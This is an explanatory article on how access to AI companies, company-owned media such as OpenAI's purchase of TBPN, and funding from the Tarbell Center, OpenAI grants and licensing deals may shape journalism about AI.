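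The reporter's expectations matter as much as what the company would actually do. If everyone believes a company's threats, it may never have to carry one out. A reporter who sees only a 50% chance of losing all access also expects to lose 45 points, and publishes. A reporter who plans to change beats soon may value each month at only 80% of the one before, which reduces the total loss to 40.

Large outlets are freer to publish critical stories than small ones because companies want to reach their audiences. If OpenAI stopped talking to The New York Times, its next product announcement would reach fewer people. A large newspaper also has other subjects to cover and several reporters who can call the same company. A newsletter that relies on interviews with AI executives for half its issues lacks these protections, and a company would lose little by cutting it off. Small outlets that never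 had access are an exception because they can't lose it.

### When companies cut reporters off

In 2005 the technology site CNET published an article about privacy that included personal details about Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, which its reporter had found with Google's search engine. Google, which now owns Google DeepMind, told CNET it would not speak to the site's reporters for a year.

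The film industry offers a clearer example of a company that needed the press. In 2017 Disney barred the Los Angeles Times from advance screenings after the newspaper investigated the company's dealings with the city of Anaheim. Other outlets boycotted screenings, and several critics' associations said they would exclude Disney's films from their awards. Disney lifted the ban within days of the newspaper reporting it. A small website without other outlets' support could not have counted on the same result.

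Similar treatment by an AI company would be harder to prove if the company did not announce it. A press office can reply after the deadline or give the next exclusive to another reporter, and the first reporter may never learn whether an earlier story was the reason. OpenAI did not respond to Piper before her first article on its exit agreements, but companies also ignore reporters whose coverage they don't object to.

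Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has punished reporters more openly. Defector's *Tech Media Propaganda Operation Makes It Official, Goes In-House At OpenAI* notes that after he bought Twitter, now X, he banned journalists who had covered the company. This is only indirect evidence about how AI companies treat the press, because the journalists lost their accounts rather than access to interviews, and Twitter was not then part of an AI business.

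### Who gets quoted

If reporters depend on companies for material, executives should appear often in their articles. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, examined 6,006 articles about AI that 500 leading outlets in 45 markets published in the first half of 2026. She works for CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients. Her report sorts the people who commented on AI into eight groups:

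| Group | Share of commentators |
|---|---|
| Chief executives | 30% |
| Other senior executives | 25% |
| Regulators | 22% |
| Academics | 14% |
| NGOs and think tanks | 3% |
| Creators | 3% |
| Journalists | 2% |
| Unions | 1% |

Executives therefore made up 55% of the commentators, about four times the share of academics. But they came from all industries, so the figure can include people who weren't promoting an AI model, such as a bank's chief executive explaining layoffs. The report's summary gives the share of chief executives as "almost half" of all commentators, but its chart shows 30%. The summary's figure is closer to the 43% in CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), which covered 12,000 articles from 2025. Because these figures are so inconsistent, it would be unwise to conclude that chief executives' share fell between the two years.

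Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, sampled AI articles published in The New York Times from January to March 2024 and classified everyone quoted or mentioned by where they worked. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from technology companies "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

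The pattern is older than ChatGPT. In 2018, Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analyzed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Its report, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, found that nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones to running shoes.

The announcement of that study also said that a third of articles relied on industry sources. A later Reuters Institute article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, described the same 33% as a share of unique sources. These two measures can differ widely. If one chief executive appears in 50 articles, and 50 academics appear once each in another 50, half the articles have an industry source, but only one of the 51 unique sources comes from industry.

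None of these counts can show why a reporter quoted somebody. A reporter may quote an executive for fear of losing access, but also because the executive knows the most about the product or because fairness requires a reply to an accusation. Counting sources by employer can also make critical reporting look like promotion. For example, a coder could reasonably classify most of the people who told Kahn about the safety team's missing computing power as industry sources.

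Reporters on other subjects also depend heavily on insiders. The Columbia Journalism Review described research which found that nearly 70% of the sources in New York Times and Associated Press coverage of the war in Afghanistan were elites, mostly in government. When a few people control most of the information, reporters will quote them often even if nobody makes a threat.

Heavy use of industry sources has not made all the coverage favorable. Sanchis found that positive articles fell from 57% of AI coverage in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared AI news across regions and found that North American coverage disproportionately emphasized cautionary values. Much of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for sentiment, and North American news was also more negative on other subjects. The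 caution may therefore reflect the region's style of journalism more than AI companies' behavior.

Coverage can be negative without being independent of the companies. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, told a conference in March that many stories that "make AI seem really scary, really complicated" are the technology companies' own narratives, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). A reporter probably loses no access by warning that AI could one day escape human control, since several chief executives say the same, but reporting that one of them cancelled a test is much riskier. To measure the effect of access, researchers would have to count criticism of the technology separately from criticism of particular companies, rather than simply count positive and negative articles.

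### OpenAI buys a talk show

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network. Two entrepreneurs, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, started the show in October 2024 and stream it live for three hours every weekday. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) described the show as a mix of industry gossip, friendly interviews with executives, and a giant gong rung to celebrate funding rounds. Altman, who called it his favorite technology show, had been a guest several times and had invested in Coogan's first company.

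OpenAI and TBPN, a daily tech show, did not disclose the sale price. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, cited a Financial Times report that put it in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The show had about 70,000 viewers per episode and roughly $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. If OpenAI paid $200 million, that is about 40 times the show's 2025 advertising revenue, or nearly $2,900 per viewer.

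Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* noted a Wall Street Journal report that TBPN's advertising business would wind down, so OpenAI does not seem to have wanted the advertising money. OpenAI gained an audience of founders, investors and executives, and two hosts whom that audience already liked. Ending the advertising business frees the hosts from pressure by advertisers but makes them dependent on OpenAI.

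#### The promise of independence

OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would continue to run its programming, choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said the contract guaranteed this. Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us", and Coogan told viewers that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show was live.

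The same announcement said that TBPN would report to Lehane. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, added that she looked forward to using the team's talent for marketing and communications "outside of the show". Coogan and Hays therefore help promote the company they discuss on air, and they answer to an executive whose conduct is sometimes news, as it was in the later Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Even if a contract stops him from vetoing a guest who wants to discuss those lawsuits, the hosts may still not want to invite one.

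Critics mostly objected that the promise missed the point. *OpenAI isn't just buying a podcast — it's buying influence* quoted Martin Peers of The Information, who asked, "Can you imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI?" Peers thought it had never been that kind of show and saw nothing wrong with that. Mike Isaac, a New York Times reporter, called the purchase "a marketing expense". Defector was harsher, arguing that nothing would have to change because TBPN had always flattered its guests. It noted that Coogan and Hays had told Isaac the year before that they did not consider themselves journalists.

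If the critics are right about the show, the public lost very little investigative journalism in the sale, since TBPN produced almost none. A commentary in Fortune (2026) defended the strategy, arguing that viewers care whether people they trust keep showing up, not "who signs the checks". But it conceded that branded content and advertising, the usual ways to make money from such a small audience, would make editorial independence hard to sustain.

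### Why owning a channel matters

Gold and Stelter traced company ownership of media to 1926, when RCA created the broadcaster NBC partly to sell radios. More recently, the trading app Robinhood launched a news outlet called Sherwood, and Plaid, which connects banks with financial apps, bought the newsletter This Week in Fintech. OpenAI may go further. Lehane told CNN that TBPN's staff would help as the company builds "our own franchises and our own channels".

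A company that can reach developers and investors only through newspapers has to talk to reporters, who may use the interview to ask about something else. Once it has its own channel, it can publish announcements without taking questions, and it has less reason to forgive a critical story. In the earlier example, the reporter's story is worth 60 points and the access is worth 90. If the company now needs the outlet less and would restore only a fifth of the access instead of half, the loss rises from 45 points to 72. The story no longer runs because the loss exceeds its value, which is still 60.

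This effect has limits. TBPN's 70,000 viewers include few of the voters and officials who decide how to regulate AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched its own technology website, Future, in 2021, but it did not last long. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told NPR that viewers may take TBPN less seriously if they come to see it as "a PR vehicle". In the survey that accompanied Sanchis' media analysis, chief executives were among the least trusted sources on AI, while almost half of respondents trusted journalists. Companies therefore still benefit from coverage they do not produce themselves.

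AI companies can also avoid difficult questions on shows they don't own. Mark Zuckerberg, who rarely gives interviews, appeared on TBPN at a Meta conference in 2025, before OpenAI bought the show. Sanchis also described podcasts as an increasingly important outlet for executives who want to talk about AI. As long as several friendly hosts compete for the same guests, a chief executive can choose among them, and a host who asks an awkward question risks losing the next interview to a rival.

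### The case for access

Reporters who refused all access would also lose executives' on-the-record statements, which others can check later. *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), for example, is a long interview from September 2026 in which Brockman discusses OpenAI's history and its approach to alignment. Even if an interviewer doesn't challenge an answer, another reporter can compare it with a document that surfaces two years later. Altman's apology over the exit agreements became much more revealing once Vox had published the papers he had signed.

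Journalists can hold a company to its promises only if somebody later checks whether it kept them. Kao told the Reuters Institute's conference that journalists write many stories about what companies say will happen but seldom check whether it did. Keeping a dated list of promises takes little work, and an outlet could assign the checking to a reporter who does not depend on the company for interviews.

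Access also lets the accused reply, which can change what readers believe. If OpenAI had not replied, readers of The New Yorker's investigation would not have known about the minutes that contradicted one of its allegations.

What reporters learn is the hardest benefit of access to measure. Somebody who has attended 20 technical briefings is more likely to notice when a company changes how it reports a test result, and knows which team to ask. In the model, this knowledge makes later critical stories cheaper to produce and more accurate, which raises their value. If it raised the value of the withheld story from 60 points to 100, the reporter would publish even if that meant losing all 90 points of access. A reporter who attends the briefings but never learns enough to make publishing worth the lost access has mainly helped the company.

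Reporters can rely less on executives by using other sources. Kao suggested working with researchers at universities and think tanks to fill the gaps in what AI companies report about themselves. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, said she often approaches the lowest-paid workers, such as those who label training data or moderate content, because they may be more willing to talk than better-paid colleagues. These workers can describe their working conditions and the material they handle, but few will know why an executive decided to release a model early.

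## Who funds reporting on AI, and does the money bias it?

A newsroom with falling revenue may struggle to pay for an AI reporter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that began in 2022, pays the salaries of AI reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Most of its money comes from donors who think advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. OpenAI also supports newsrooms, and many publishers are either selling articles to AI companies or suing them for using articles without permission.

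### Donors who worry about AI

Tarbell's main program is a one-year fellowship, with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. The center also gives reporters grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual projects. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists the six subjects the center wanted covered, including frontier AI companies, labor and China.

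Tani reported in October 2026 that Tarbell would also start funding whole newsrooms and large projects (*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, 2026). Most of these grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000 (Abu-Fadel, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, 2026), though Tarbell may give selected projects several million dollars. Hamilton thought a deep investigation could cost $250,000, so a $500,000 grant would cover two at that price. The first two grants were $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose (Roush, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, 2026).

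Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, counts about $26 million in donations to Tarbell since 2022:

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away the fortune of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn cofounded Skype. Both men have long supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival. Both also invested in Anthropic in 2021, so some reporters who investigate OpenAI get their salaries from people who invested in its main competitor.

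The Pulitzer Center, which is separate from the Pulitzer Prizes, runs a smaller program with different donors. *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* lists the Center's nine fellows for 2026–27, who each receive up to $25,000 over ten months. Even if all nine get the maximum, the $225,000 total is less than Tarbell gave one NPR team. Supporters include the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Luminate, and Omidyar Network. The last two both grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

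The Pulitzer Center's AI fellows mostly cover present harms, such as surveillance, unfair welfare systems and the environmental effects of data centers. The center's *AI Accountability Network* reports that Meta removed 14 Instagram profiles containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material after a report by the Brazilian outlet Núcleo. The center has accused large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting the idea that AI is inevitable or could cause human extinction. The first complaint applies to OpenAI's grants, and the second is awkward for Tarbell because its largest donors take the risk of extinction seriously.

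### Money from AI companies

OpenAI has given most of its journalism grants to organizations that support local news. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* describes OpenAI's two agreements with the American Journalism Project, a nonprofit that funds local newsrooms. OpenAI also supports the Lenfest Institute, which places AI engineers in newspapers and other local outlets for two years. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Microsoft matched OpenAI's first contribution to the institute, but OpenAI funded the second alone.

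| Recipient | OpenAI's cash | Credits for its products |
|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Lenfest Institute, 2024 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| American Journalism Project, July 2026 | $5 million | $3 million |
| Lenfest Institute, September 2026 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $17.5 million | $15.5 million |

This adds up to more than Tarbell has received, although the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. Tarbell pays people to report on AI, while OpenAI mostly pays newsrooms to use it. At The Philadelphia Inquirer, for example, a Lenfest engineer built a chatbot that searches the newspaper's archives.

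None of these programs is known to require favorable coverage. The first Lenfest agreement did not give OpenAI or Microsoft a license to use the newspapers' articles, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*. Lenfest says it won't fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing. Werdmuller (2026), who took part in the program while running technology at ProPublica, wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* that he never felt he had to abandon the newsroom's careful approach to AI. His account is useful, but he has left ProPublica and declined to describe how the project went there.

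Credits can make a newspaper dependent on the company that provides them, even if nobody asks for favorable coverage. The Inquirer recently used AI to process more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. When the credits run out, the newspaper will have to pay for such work itself, switch to another company or stop.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Axios went further by paying for reporting directly. OpenAI agreed to fund four local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama, for three years. Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told Nieman Lab that the sum was "significant" but would not disclose it. He said Axios planned to keep the newsrooms open if the funding stopped, and that nothing it did depended on OpenAI.

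In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for graduate students and faculty at two journalism schools, the City University of New York's Newmark school and Northwestern's Medill. Someone who learns to report with ChatGPT may keep using it, but that does not mean they will cover OpenAI less critically.

### Licenses, lawsuits and owners

Licensing deals can involve much more money than grants. In these deals, a publisher lets an AI company use its articles, for example in a chatbot's answers, in return for cash, credits or both. News Corp agreed to one with OpenAI in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. That is less than 1% of News Corp's annual revenue, but a small publisher could depend far more heavily on a much smaller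 deal.

Other publishers would gain if OpenAI lost in court. The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital have sued it for copyright infringement. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) was still fighting an order to give the news plaintiffs 20 million logs of ChatGPT conversations, arguing that this would violate users' privacy. A newspaper may therefore be reporting on OpenAI while the newspaper's lawyers are demanding OpenAI's records. A critical article might increase the pressure to settle, though it is unlikely to change how a judge applies copyright law.

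News outlets' owners may also have a financial interest in AI. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cites reports that The Washington Post published editorials, podcasts and guest columns in favor of data centers, often without clearly disclosing Jeff Bezos's interest. Bezos owns the Post and is the largest shareholder in Amazon, which operates data centers and has invested heavily in Anthropic. These were opinion pieces, so they do not show that he influenced the paper's reporters.

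### The NBC News dispute

In August 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In a post that spread widely in October, Calvin accused the company of intimidation. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the company's legal fight with Elon Musk.

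NBC News published a story about OpenAI's legal threats against several nonprofit critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI. Tarbell was paying the reporter's salary, and the institute was one of Tarbell's donors. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding, and NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article. Tani's December account implies both October and November as the month the story ran. October seems more likely, since Krietzberg was covering OpenAI's subpoenas by October 14.

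OpenAI declined to comment to Tani, who wrote that the company was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting rather than by the reporting itself. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, accused OpenAI of trying to "discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the factual findings". He said Tarbell never directs its fellows' coverage, assignments or angles.

OpenAI was right that readers should have been told about the connection. The institute had given $150,000, less than 1% of the donations Manifund lists, though its share was larger in 2025, before the most recent grants. Even a small donation is relevant when the donor appears in the story. But the subpoenas were real regardless of the funding, and Calvin had described his publicly.

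The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, made a broader case against Tarbell in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. It acknowledged that some articles were positive, but noted that the fellows who wrote them often wrote negative ones too. It also noted that NBC had taken on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

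The review did not give the number of articles in each category or compare the fellows with other AI reporters. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether Tarbell's money changed anything. Several subjects the Examiner listed, such as deepfakes, cheating and data centers' energy use, are common in ordinary AI coverage and are not special concerns of effective altruists.

Tani thought that the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he advised editors to think twice about accepting "journalists paid by an outside organization with an ideological point of view". Semafor, where he works, had taken a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

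### What an editorial firewall stops

Abu-Fadel described two firewalls at Tarbell, meaning rules that keep funders out of decisions about stories. One separates donors from Tarbell's own work, and the other separates Tarbell from the newsrooms it supports. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with Platformer, Newton's newsletter. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the fellows answered to the outlets' own editors.

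If everyone follows the rules, a firewall between a newsroom and its donors stops a donor from asking for a softer headline or demanding to read a draft. CJR reported that reporters at Votebeat, a nonprofit newsroom that covers elections, do not speak to funders, attend fundraising events or suggest possible donors. This also makes indirect requests harder, because a reporter who never meets a funder can't pick up hints about what would please them.

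A firewall does not stop donors from choosing which subjects get reporters. Suppose an editor thinks a new health reporter would be worth $110,000 a year to the newspaper and a new AI reporter $60,000. Each would cost $90,000, so the editor would hire only the health reporter. If a donor offers to fund the AI reporter, the editor will accept, and the newspaper will publish more about AI even if the donor never interferes with a story. The public may well gain, since the newspaper can still hire the health reporter. But if the editing staff can supervise only one more person, the editor will choose the AI reporter, who is worth $60,000 to the newspaper for free, over the health reporter, who is worth only $20,000 after salary. The newspaper will then have less health coverage than it would have had without the donation.

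The Tarbell Center's grants are meant to influence which subjects reporters cover. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, the center said it wanted every major newsroom to have reporters with a deep understanding of AI's risks to society, and set a goal of supporting 10,000 stories by 2030. The extra reporters correct an imbalance if newsrooms gave these risks too little attention, but create one if the risks are exaggerated. Whether the money biases coverage overall therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which editorial policies cannot determine.

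Tarbell also influences who gets the jobs, because it interviews applicants first and newsrooms can choose only from those it sends them, though they can reject any of them. The center told the Washington Examiner that it welcomed a wide range of perspectives, and it says on its website that it selects for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

That distinction is hard to maintain. In its appeal to donors, Tarbell listed journalists' skepticism about transformative AI and its risks among the reasons newsrooms would cover AI poorly, and attributed this skepticism mainly to a failure to study the evidence. An interviewer who believes this could honestly mistake a skeptical applicant for an uninformed one. Tarbell also advertised on a forum for effective altruists, where its post *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* said that journalists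 could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". This sounds closer to Tofel's description of advocates than of journalists.

Self-censorship is the hardest kind of influence to prevent, because nobody has to ask for anything. A fellow may hope for another funded year, and the newsroom may want another free reporter. Suppose an editor thinks that a critical article about Coefficient Giving would raise the chance of losing a $75,000 fellow by ten percentage points. The expected cost is:

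10% × $75,000 = $7,500

If a publisher has a license worth $50 million a year, an article that raises the chance of losing the deal by one percentage point has an expected cost of $500,000, twice the cost of a $250,000 investigation. A firewall helps if the editor doesn't know how much money is at stake, or if the publisher never punishes the newsroom for losing it. But most large deals are public, so editors are likely to know about them.

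Self-censorship would probably do the most damage to coverage of the donors. A Tarbell-funded reporter has no financial reason to protect OpenAI, but may hesitate to investigate a foundation that provides 89% of Tarbell's money. Transformer, a publication that Tarbell runs, promises in its *Editorial standards and ethics* to disclose such connections when it reports on its funders, but readers won't see a disclosure if nobody writes the story.

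### What the evidence shows

The best evidence that money can influence coverage comes from advertising. Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante, Brian Knight and Ananya Sen studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Readers want to know about recalls, but manufacturers would prefer that they didn't. Official records list every recall, so the researchers could see which ones newspapers ignored. They found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The bias was smaller where newspapers competed for readers and larger where online platforms competed with them more for advertising.

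Advertisers' influence may depend on the outlet. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found in 2006 that three personal-finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that bought advertisements in them, but found no such pattern at The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. Five publications is a small sample, but the result makes sense, since losing one advertiser hurts a national newspaper less than it hurts a magazine that sells most of its advertising space to one industry. Miller's research on accounting fraud, mentioned earlier, also found no sign of advertisers' influence.

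Grants seem to work differently. For a 2019 study, Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed foundation staff and the journalists they supported at nonprofit outlets that cover international news. They found that the foundations did not try to dictate what journalists wrote, but led them toward longer stories on certain subjects and toward reporting that could show an impact. This matches what both critics and supporters of Tarbell describe. However, interviews are better at revealing changes that people notice than ones they don't.

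There seems to be no comparable study of AI coverage by outlets that have grants or licenses. Researchers could compare an outlet's coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic before and after the outlet signed a deal with OpenAI. If critical articles fell from 30% to 20% of its OpenAI coverage but stayed at 30% of its Anthropic coverage, the deal would be a plausible cause. Researchers would also need to check whether coverage changed in the same way at outlets without a deal, since OpenAI might have done less that deserved criticism.

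For now, the clearest evidence is that several outlets published damaging stories after their owners had signed deals with the companies involved:

| Outlet | Deal | Later story |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | OpenAI, April 2024 | OpenAI's shorter safety tests, April 2025 |
| The Wall Street Journal | OpenAI, May 2024 | The Tumbler Ridge killer's account, February 2026 |
| The New Yorker | OpenAI, August 2024 | Altman's conduct, April 2026 |
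| Reuters | Meta, October 2024 | Meta's rules for chatbots, August 2025 |
| Axios | OpenAI, January 2025 | OpenAI's revenue, $20 billion lower than reported, October 2026 |

Vox Media also announced a deal with OpenAI on May 29, 2024, a week after Vox published the signed exit documents, so the two companies were probably negotiating while Piper was reporting. A license doesn't prevent an outlet from investigating its business partner. But the table can't show how many stories editors dropped, or whether smaller publishers are as willing to take the risk.

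The evidence on Tarbell's fellows is mostly personal accounts. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 grant to the center, wrote that its journalists made fewer factual errors than others who had interviewed him and often asked critical questions. He has read the articles closely, but he shares many of the donors' concerns. Rocket Drew, whom Tarbell placed at The Information, wrote the article on Sutskever's deposition that revealed OpenAI's merger talks with Anthropic. His source was sworn testimony, so a skeptical reader can judge the reporting without trusting his funders.

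### Disclosure, pooled funds and unrestricted grants

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. When a funder supports coverage of a subject, The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers women, promises to note that alongside the articles. Jessica Huseman, Votebeat's editorial director, told CJR that disclosure also helps a newsroom's own staff, who can check the list of donors if their employer publishes something out of character.

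The NBC case shows how disclosure can fail when money passes through an intermediary. Even if a note had disclosed that Tarbell paid the reporter, most readers would not have known that the Future of Life Institute had helped fund Tarbell. To catch this, an editor would have to check every organization in a story against the donors of every group that supports the newsroom. Even a perfect disclosure covers only a published article, so readers can't learn from it which subjects no donor wanted to fund.

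Sharene Azmi of the Institute for Nonprofit News, which vets its members' independence, thinks people worry too much about donors. She told CJR that people once had the same worry about advertisers. That comparison is less reassuring than she intended, because Beattie and his coauthors found that newspapers gave less coverage to car recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly.

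Pooled funds make newsrooms less dependent on one donor. Humanity AI combines money from several foundations, and Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists journalism among the causes the fund supports. A fund with ten equal contributors loses 10% of its money if one leaves, whereas Tarbell would have to replace most of its income if Coefficient Giving stopped supporting it. But foundations with similar opinions will probably still fund similar stories when they pool their money. Some of Humanity AI's foundations also support the Pulitzer Center directly, so a newsroom that offended them could lose money from both the fund and the center.

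Unrestricted grants reduce a donor's influence over what a newsroom covers, because the newsroom decides how to spend the money. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, including local newsrooms, and said recipients could use any company's AI products or none. But the foundation chose the recipients, favored organizations that wanted to explore AI, and owns a large stake in OpenAI. A newsroom that hopes for another grant may still cover the company cautiously.

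Unrestricted money also has a drawback for anyone who wants more scrutiny of AI companies, because an editor who receives $250,000 with no conditions may sensibly spend it on covering city hall. As a compromise, a donor could restrict a grant to AI reporting but commit several years of funding in advance and have no say over which companies or risks the reporters cover. A donor who disliked a story could then refuse to renew the grant but could not quickly end the reporter's job.

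A newsroom or grantmaker can also refuse money, but this is easier when the sum is small. In September 2026, Tarbell returned all $28,650 it raised through Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tarbell would have had to close most of its programs to return the $23.1 million from Coefficient Giving.
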